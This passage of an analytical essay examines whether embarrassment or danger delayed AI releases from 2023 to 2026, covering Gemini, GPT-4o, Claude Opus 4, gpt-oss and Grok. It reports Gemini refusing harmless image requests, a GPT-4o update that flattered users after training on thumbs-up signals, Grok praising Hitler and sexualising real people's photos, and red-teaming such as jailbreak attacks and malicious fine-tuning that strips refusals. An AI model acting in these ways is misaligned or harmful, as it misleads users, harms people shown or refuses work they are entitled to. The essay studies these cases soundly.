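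His answer is unusually direct evidence that embarrassment affected a release, but it was a sarcastic reply on social media from someone who thought the critics were wrong. Meta also had other reasons for caution. The New York Times (2023) reported that a colleague had warned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that releasing models openly could attract regulators who were already pursuing the company. Zuckerberg still wanted to release a project quickly.

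Meta released Llama to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access. About a week after the release, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread online. Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the approval process still balanced "responsibility and openness".

A leak was very likely from the start. If each of the 4,000 recipients independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one did was 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Even at 0.01% each, it was about 33%. A form like this offers little protection against a determined criminal but much more against ridicule, because the people most likely to get the files are researchers who know what to expect, and the public has no official website to screenshot.

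In July 2023 Meta dropped most of these precautions. It made the next version, Llama 2, free for commercial and research use, which Fast Company called an about-face.

### Embarrassment against commercial gain

The three companies' decisions make sense if each compared the cost of further bad press with the value of keeping its product online.

| | Galactica | ChatGPT | Bing's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
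| Fault known before launch | Low truthfulness score in Meta's own paper | Invented facts, admitted in the announcement | Hostile replies from an earlier model |
| Public reaction | Mostly hostile, from scientists | Mostly enthusiastic | Alarm and fascination |
| Value of keeping it online | Data for further research | Millions of users and a lead over rivals | A chance to take searches from Google |
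| Response | Removed after two days | Kept online | Kept online with shorter conversations |

A cheap fix can save a product that a company would otherwise withdraw. If the fix costs *k* and reduces the cost of bad press to *c*, the company keeps the product whenever its value, *G*, is greater than *k* + *c*. Galactica was a research project with no revenue, so *G* was close to zero and even a few days of bad press outweighed it. Microsoft had much to gain from Bing, and limiting chats to six turns was a cheap fix.

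Any decision can be explained afterwards by saying that the gain must have been larger or smaller than the embarrassment, so this reasoning risks being circular. For Galactica and Bing, though, there is separate evidence that the gains differed. Meta had licensed Galactica for non-commercial use only, while Microsoft was openly competing for Google's search business.

Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, is a better comparison for Bing because it involves the same company and a similarly famous brand. Microsoft shut down Tay within a day in 2016, but kept Bing's chatbot running through a weeks-long scandal in 2023. Tay's posts were worse, and anyone on Twitter could see them, whereas Bing's replies appeared in private conversations until testers published them. Microsoft also understood Bing's problem well enough to reduce it quickly. These differences partly explain why Microsoft kept Bing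 running, but it also had little to lose by closing Tay.

The sceptics' claim therefore needs qualifying, because embarrassment stopped a product only when the company had little to gain from keeping it. Otherwise, the company limited the product or put up with the criticism. The same trade-off had just led Google to announce Bard. As with Tay and Zo, the companies had little risk of catastrophe to weigh.

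## 2024: Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google stopped its chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard, from generating images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. The results, including Black popes and Asian-looking Nazi soldiers, had spread across the internet. Google kept the feature off for six months. The pictures embarrassed Google but posed no risk of mass harm. In the same period Google and OpenAI were testing their models for abilities that could cause mass harm, so the companies' handling of embarrassing problems can be compared with their handling of dangerous ones.

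### From launch to pause

Gemini produced its pictures with Imagen 2, a separate Google model that generates images from text. In the week of 19 February, users of X posted screenshots of dark-skinned Vikings and Black Founding Fathers of the United States. One picture showed Google's two founders as Asian men. VentureBeat reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Paul Graham joined the critics and that the story made the front page of the New York Post.

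Some of the complaints were exaggerated. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* describes a conspiracy theory that Google was deliberately removing white people from its pictures. Some people claimed that Gemini altered people's race outside historical scenes, but the magazine could not reproduce this. Other journalists said the chatbot had refused requests for images of Black people as well as white people.

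Google at first planned to fix the feature without turning it off. On 21 February it said that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark" in some historical pictures. Jack Krawczyk, a product director for Gemini, said his team would adjust the tool for historical requests and keep showing a variety of people for open-ended ones, such as a person walking a dog. The next day, according to an Associated Press report in Quartz, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and said an improved version would follow soon.

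By 27 February, critics were also attacking Gemini's written answers, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. That day Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo, which Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed in full. Pichai promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red-teaming. He also urged staff to build on the AI products Google had recently announced, so he evidently wanted more careful launches without slowing the company down.

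### Why Gemini drew the wrong people

Google explained the fault on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a post by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. He said it had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He named two things that had gone wrong.

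The tuning for variety did not exclude requests where variety was plainly wrong. A request for a German soldier in 1943 limits who should appear in the picture, even if it doesn't mention race. Gemini treated such a request much like the one for football players.

Gemini had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it misclassified them as sensitive. Raghavan said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that. Refusing such requests gave the impression that Google objected to drawing certain groups.

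Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked or whether anyone had noticed the problem before launch. Semafor's reporter blamed the guardrails added on top of the model and thought nobody at Google had meant to produce such pictures. Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, suspected that Google had given its engineers too few resources for a delicate job, according to Popular Science.

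Google added the variety setting to avoid the opposite scandal, in which image generators showed too little variety. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, researchers criticised it for drawing only men when asked for a builder and only women when asked for a flight attendant. Other tools drew mostly white people in professional jobs.

Tuning that improves most pictures may still make the worst ones worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that users ask for a million pictures of people a day and 1% of the requests are historical. If the tuning improves the other 990,000 pictures and spoils the 10,000 historical ones, most users are better off, and the average score on a test of everyday requests goes up. But critics can ridicule the developer by sharing just one of the spoiled pictures, such as an absurd picture of a soldier. A developer that wants to avoid ridicule therefore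 has to search for rare, conspicuous failures, and each new guardrail can create some.

Google probably had other motives for the variety setting besides avoiding bad press. A tool that draws every doctor as a white man serves many users badly and may reinforce a stereotype, even if the press never reports it. Google had also applied a fairness principle years earlier to Meena, LaMDA's predecessor.

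### A fast response to a public complaint

Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, supported the pause but found its speed hard to reconcile with the industry's past. He told the Associated Press that research had repeatedly shown image generators leaving out or stereotyping marginalised groups, yet Google acted within days when the complaint was about white people. If he is right, two faults of the same type drew very different responses, and the difference between them was how much publicity they got.

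The comparison is fairer than most because neither fault could cause a catastrophe and both concern who appears in a picture. But the older bias is harder to remove. Ghosh said that nobody could build an image generator overnight that did no such harm, whereas Google could probably teach Gemini to respect historical context. Google had also tried to correct the older bias before launch, and that attempt led to the newer mistake. The publicity explains why Google paused the feature so quickly better than it explains the company's priorities over several years.

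### Alphabet's shares

Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4.5% on Monday 26 February. The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race* put the loss at about $70 billion, and BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) put it at $80 billion. The higher figure fits better, since 4.5% of Alphabet's market value of roughly $1.8 trillion is $81 billion.

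Alphabet's shares kept falling that week. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the company's loss in value since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 0.6% over the same days, according to a copy of the report in the DP Tribune. That leaves a fall of 4.8 percentage points, or about $86 billion, that the wider market doesn't explain.

The embarrassing pictures alone do not explain the fall in Alphabet's shares. The largest drop came four days after the New York Post put them on its front page, and investors who cared only about the pictures would have sold sooner. BNN Bloomberg wrote that all that mattered to Alphabet's investors was whether the company could get AI right. They may have taken the episode, like Bard's mistake about the telescope a year earlier, as a sign that Google was losing to its rivals. Whatever caused the fall,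 Google's managers had reason to dread another week like it.

### Images of people return

Google announced the feature's return on 28 August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots*, 2024). In February it had promised a new version "soon". The new version used a better model, Imagen 3. At first, only paying and business customers could use it to draw people, and only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* said the tool would not draw minors, photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, and warned that some pictures would still be wrong.

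Google said it had made technical improvements, written better tests and done more red-teaming before restoring the feature. If it had only been waiting for people to lose interest, it could have restored the feature months earlier. But its announcement included no measurements showing that the historical errors had gone, so outsiders had to take the improvement on trust. Starting with subscribers limited the number of people who could produce an embarrassing picture. It also gave everyone else a reason to subscribe, which Google invited them to do in the announcement.

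The six months Google waited to relaunch the feature matter more to the sceptics' claim than the pause itself. Google paused the feature in response to a scandal already under way, but by the summer it was still choosing not to relaunch a popular type of product, and the known risk was more ridicule. The risk of embarrassment therefore delayed a release in this case. Google lost little by waiting, though, because Gemini could still answer questions and draw anything other than people.

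### Tests for dangerous abilities

Google had tested the first Gemini models for *dangerous capabilities*, abilities that could help cause large-scale harm. The results appear in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which Google later expanded to cover Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot launched in February 2024.

The testers gave the models hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. They also had the models try to persuade or deceive human volunteers in conversation. Experts asked the models 50 hostile questions on each of biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to a novice. For chemical weapons, the testers used more than 360 questions with fixed answers.

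OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-4o, the model it launched in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and the worst of these was the model's overall rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below.

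| Ability | Gemini models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Solved various entry-level challenges, but struggled when a challenge needed longer planning | Rated low. Given ten attempts at each task, solved 19% of high-school challenges, none at university level and 1% at professional level |
| Help with weapons | Unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm | Rated low for biological threats |
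| Persuasion | Sometimes deceived or influenced volunteers, with mixed results overall | Rated borderline medium. Its articles and chatbots beat human-written articles in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall |
| Acting without human help | Not close to succeeding at most tasks in acquiring resources and improving itself | Rated low. Completed none of 100 trials of copying and sustaining itself |

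These evaluations found low capability, so they could not have stopped a release. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium, and Google has not said that its results changed any release. The two companies' 2024 launches are therefore not evidence that either would have ignored a bad result.

According to Google's report, the company judged whether a model was ready to launch using the categories in its content policies, which covered hate speech, harassment and instructions for making weapons, among other things. Google ran tests in these categories on every version of Gemini that went into its products. It ran tests for dangerous capabilities only on certain versions with greater or new abilities, and called them an "early warning system" for deciding where to invest in safety.

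A company has good reason to run the two kinds of test at different rates, because a little extra training can change how politely a model answers but seldom makes a model that is bad at hacking good at it. Still, an early warning stops a release only if someone has decided beforehand which result would stop it. Google published thresholds in its own safety framework in May 2024. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that a newer model was much better at hacking but still below the threshold, and that Google was responding by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

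### OpenAI's one-week schedule

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the episode anonymously. Fortune (2024), citing its own sources, later reported that safety testers had nine days.

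OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to finish them. He said the team had prepared for weeks with practice runs and booked evaluators in several cities, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

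He also said that in April the team and the company's leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. Danger therefore had some influence over the release, because a dangerous result would have changed which model the public got, though not the release date. The plan also depended on the advisers who reviewed the results, and the team had warned them that they would have little time to do so.

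Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did, so the hurry probably didn't change the outcome. Expecting a pass is a reasonable ground for testing less thoroughly, up to a point, but a habit of quick testing becomes riskier as models improve. Suppose, to use invented figures, that staff thought there was a 1% chance that the model had a dangerous ability, and that a month of testing would find it nine times in ten but a week only six times in ten. Testing for a week instead of a month would raise the chance of unknowingly releasing a dangerous model from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the chance of a dangerous ability were 20%, the same hurry would raise the risk from 2% to 8%.

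The research organisations METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o's ability to act autonomously and to scheme only after OpenAI had released the text version. OpenAI published its full account of the tests on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4o's voice feature for more safety tests. More than 100 outside testers tested GPT-4o between March and late June, mostly its use of speech. In rare cases the model unexpectedly began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI also worried that people could use it for fraud, to identify strangers from recordings, or to produce erotic speech. It found that voice added no meaningful catastrophic risk. OpenAI thus gave more time to a feature that could deceive or embarrass people than to the catastrophic-risk tests of the underlying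 model. But voice was new, and staff had good reason to expect more surprises from it than from another text model.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. That same month, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Persuasion was the only area in which GPT-4o had scored above "low", and some critics singled out its removal in Fortune (2025).

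### AI Overviews and Recall

Google faced ridicule again in May 2024, less than three months after Pichai promised better launches. It had just begun showing AI Overviews, summaries written by AI, above ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. One advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce so the cheese would stick, apparently drawing on an old Reddit joke. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, advice that came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

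Google restricted AI Overviews but did not pause them. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that the company had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and of users' posts where they could mislead. Some of the advice in AI Overviews could have injured someone who followed it, a risk that Gemini's inaccurate images of Vikings did not pose. If Google had decided by possible harm, it would have had more reason to pause AI Overviews than Gemini's images of people.

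Commercial value better explains Google's choice. Pictures of people were a minor part of Gemini, while AI Overviews were central to Google's defence of its search business against chatbots. Google could also switch off summaries for the kinds of question that had produced bad answers, much as Microsoft had shortened Bing's conversations, but it had no equally quick fix for the pictures.

Microsoft's Recall feature had a more serious fault. The company announced it on 20 May 2024 for a new line of computers due on sale on 18 June. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could later search for anything they had seen. The pictures stayed on the computer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that malicious software could read the text Recall had extracted from them. A thief who got into the computer could have collected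 months of messages and bank details at once. Another researcher published a free tool for copying this text.

On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off by default, encrypt its data further, and require a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open it. On 13 June it postponed the general launch. Testers did not get Recall until November, and Microsoft began the wider release in April 2025, with the new protections in place.

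Recall is one of the few products held back in this period that had a real security weakness. But Microsoft was ready to ship it until outsiders publicised the problem. The publicity was especially awkward because a US government review board had severely criticised Microsoft's security in April, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff in May to put security ahead of new features. Beaumont and his colleagues had the same role as doctors and scientists in Carpenter's account of the FDA. They could recognise the danger, and Microsoft needed their trust, so its concern for its reputation protected customers from a real harm.

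## 2025: danger thresholds, a withdrawn ChatGPT update and Grok's scandals

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that some of their new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Both companies added safeguards and released them. OpenAI also postponed a downloadable model by about three weeks to test it further. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days of launching it, while xAI launched a new Grok model the day after its chatbot praised Hitler.

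| Product | Problem | When the company acted | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help with weapons | Before launch | Released with extra safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Before launch | Released with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, August 2025 | Possible misuse after retraining | Before launch | Delayed about three weeks, then released |
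| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Extreme flattery | After launch | Withdrawn after about three days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | After launch | Replies paused, new model launched the next day |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Sexualised pictures of real people | After launch | Kept, with restrictions |

### Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). They are meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's policy requires them when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards,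 so it applied them as a precaution and said it might later remove them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a TIME report that evaluators thought the model might help novices build bioweapons.

The main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that get past a model's defences reliably enough to extract a long series of instructions. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

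Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Copying a one-terabyte file at 10 megabytes a second, for example, would take about 28 hours, which gives security staff time to notice.

The threshold did not stop the release, and Anthropic's account mentions no delay. One reason is that the company had begun work on the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A policy that requires safeguards before release causes a delay only if the model is ready first, so a company that takes its threshold seriously and prepares early enough will show no delay.

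A company willing to launch without the safeguards would also have launched with them. The release of Opus 4 therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited, because it never had to choose between waiting and breaking its own voluntary policy. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, which annoys paying customers. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks before any scandal, so concern about danger changed the product even though it didn't change whether the public got it.

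### ChatGPT agent's "High" rating

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run programs and carry out errands such as booking travel. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). In OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and chose the rating as a precaution.

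The test results were mixed. On a set of 108 questions about fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures, the agent beat earlier models but scored below 42%, the median for scientists who took the test. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also gave people without training in biology an hour-long quiz on making a biological weapon. On questions about abrin, a poison, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The study was large enough to detect only a big improvement, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would matter to a patient attacker.

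OpenAI chose the higher rating because several small improvements can add up. Each recent model was only slightly better than the one before, but OpenAI's models had already been close to the threshold. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because it was barely more convincing than the version already public.

A High rating calls for safeguards rather than a halt. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, and added one program to spot conversations about biology and another to judge whether an answer was dangerous. In tests, the trained agent replied safely to 87.9% of the hardest prompts. The first program caught 96% of biological content, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult test set. If the three layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the hardest prompts would get a dangerous answer (12.1% × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838)).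 The real figure could well be higher, since a prompt that gets past one layer may also get past the next. But OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of questions, and planned to ban people who kept trying.

OpenAI changed the product before launch in response to outsiders' findings. The British government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched all of them. Biologists hired to defeat the safeguards submitted 179 conversations, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the gap or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

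The system card doesn't mention a delay. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the card, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls against theft that its framework requires at the High level. The review adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly check whether it had been met. In August OpenAI released GPT-5 with the same precautionary rating, so within a month of first using the High rating, the company was routinely launching products under it.

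### OpenAI delays its open-weight model

OpenAI could add monitors to ChatGPT agent because the agent ran on OpenAI's computers. The company was also preparing gpt-oss, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain. On 12 July The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had postponed the release, planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests, and had given no new date. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it once people had copies. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

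*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests. Developers usually check whether a model refuses dangerous requests before publishing it, but this reveals little about an open-weight model because an attacker can train the refusals away. The researchers therefore played the attacker themselves, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model but had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time.

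They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it complied with nearly all of them. To make it as dangerous as possible in biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert mistakes into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They trained it to hack using capture-the-flag challenges.

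The retrained model still did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

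Wallace and colleagues also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Still, GovAI warned that this kind of reasoning about rivals' models could let small risks accumulate.

Outside reviewers had some influence. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. After METR asked for further checks on one biology test, OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated the models' performance. But OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed the company's approval to publish its review.

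METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not said what test result would count as High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model passed, but not how close it came to failing or what score would have blocked its release.

Unlike Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, for which the companies reported no delay, gpt-oss came out later than planned. No scandal had forced OpenAI to act, and Clark's explanation fits the particular risk of a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released. But the delay cost OpenAI little revenue, because it was going to give the model away. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips reports that Altman had also announced a delay in June, and interprets the July delay as a sign of how hard it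 was to keep up with Chinese open models. OpenAI may also have welcomed the extra time because a disappointing model would have embarrassed it. The published tests make the safety explanation more credible than Altman's announcement alone would, but they did not lead OpenAI to withhold anything.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Three months earlier, OpenAI had released a flawed model despite a warning from its own testers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people excessively. When someone mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter *sycophancy*.

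OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

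The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an *A/B test*, in which a company gives different versions to small groups of users and compares how they respond. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that people preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

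After testing the update, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times, however, that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Either way, OpenAI knew that experienced staff had doubts, and it launched the update because users in its trial had liked the model.

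The release rules in force at the time don't fit the sceptics' view. OpenAI could block a launch if formal tests showed that a model could help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. It measured invented facts and deception mostly to track progress, not to stop a release. In practice, though, the danger tests had not yet stopped a release, while OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within a few days because of its embarrassing personality.

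### OpenAI restores another flattering version

Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, three days after the update had reached everyone, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The withdrawal looks like a response to ridicule, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode an "embarrassing reputational stumble". But the flaw could also hurt people. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT praised hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a flaw that harmed even a tiny share of them could harm many people. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could encourage anger and impulsive acts, and raised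 concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had trained and released a model with "different goals than they want for it", because under OpenAI's own specification ChatGPT was not supposed to be sycophantic. Sycophancy isn't catastrophic in itself, but a company that accidentally trains a model to seek approval might make the same kind of mistake with a more powerful one.

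The version OpenAI restored is better evidence of its motives than how fast it acted. It returned to the March version, which Altman acknowledged was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the model that people were mocking but left hundreds of millions of users with a milder form of the same fault. Altman had received emails in March about strange, intense conversations with ChatGPT, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of mental distress, so it may not have understood how serious the milder fault was.

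The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to the April update, and they can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But they suggest that the harm from an overly agreeable chatbot was much more serious than bad business advice.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the model. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less flattering and resisted delusions better, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same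 interest in bringing people back had helped get the flattering update released in April.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and the launch of Grok 4

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its Nazi references were unprompted. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company later said a faulty update had been live for 16 hours, about as long as Microsoft had left Tay online.

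xAI blamed old instructions that the update had put back into use. They told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep people engaged. When a post was hateful, Grok tended to continue in the same way. Musk's shorter explanation was that the bot had been too compliant with users.

Governments as well as users objected to Grok. Maginative reported a complaint to the European Commission about its remarks on Polish politicians, and said Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan.

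None of this delayed xAI's next model. During the scandal Grok posted that Grok 4 was due to launch the next day, in a message quoted by The Post Millennial. Musk presented the model in a livestream on 9 July, an event pictured in Ticong's *Grok's Meltdown* (2025). xAI did not publish its apology and full explanation of what had gone wrong with the chatbot until the night of Friday 11 July, after it had launched the new model.

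xAI blamed the code and instructions around the chatbot, not the underlying language model. Grok 4 was a new language model, and if xAI had already found the bad instructions, waiting would not have made it safer. But a company worried about its reputation could have delayed the launch by a week with little harm to itself, if only to avoid presenting a new Grok while people were still sharing the old one's praise of Hitler.

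On 14 July, six days after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so officials had probably chosen xAI before the scandal. The announcement is weak evidence that they approved of Grok's conduct, but it shows that xAI didn't lose the contract over the posts.

### Sexualised images of real people

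Around the start of 2026, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X.

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, and those who did were easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. About five days later, after further pressure from governments, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

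This was more than an embarrassment, because it harmed the people in the photographs whether or not newspapers reported it. But it was not a catastrophe in the sense of mass casualties or loss of control. xAI could have foreseen the harm, since other developers had restricted pictures of real people for years. Google, for instance, did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people when it restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in 2024.

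### Whose opinion counts at xAI

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for six months because of pictures that were mostly absurd. Grok's posts were far more offensive, yet xAI had the chatbot replying again within days and launched a new model in the meantime. This suggests that the severity of an embarrassment does not by itself determine whether a company holds back a release.

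The difference makes more sense if a scandal hurts a company only as much as the people it depends on care about it. Google depends on advertisers, outside shareholders and billions of people who trust its search engine. Musk controls xAI, so he could decide for himself how much criticism to accept, and he might be pleased by an answer that would humiliate Google. Some of Grok's audience enjoyed the scandal. Engadget describes users who complained about the fix and called for "MechaHitler" to return. Maginative quotes Musk's complaint about training data, which was that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense. This fits Wei Dai's suggestion that the flaw most likely to block a release at xAI is "wokeness".

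Another explanation is that Grok was too valuable for xAI to abandon. It was the company's main product, whereas pictures of people were a minor feature of Gemini. Microsoft had likewise kept its Bing chatbot through a scandal because it hoped to win searches from Google. But Grok's commercial value is a weaker explanation for why xAI wouldn't postpone Grok 4 even briefly, or why it first responded to the outcry over sexualised images by limiting the feature to subscribers.

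xAI's defenders can fairly reply that the company changed its system after both scandals. In July it removed the faulty code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published Grok's new standing instructions, which let outsiders look for bad ones. In January it restricted image editing twice. Embarrassment therefore did affect Grok, much as it had affected Bing, and the claim that xAI simply ignored criticism is wrong.

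But xAI made these changes after the posts and pictures were public, and it made the stricter change to image editing while regulators were threatening action. The women in the altered photographs were not necessarily xAI's customers and had little influence over its owner. Governments could act for them because the pictures were public and the harm was obvious. Neither victims nor regulators would have had such evidence of a dangerous ability that nobody had yet used.

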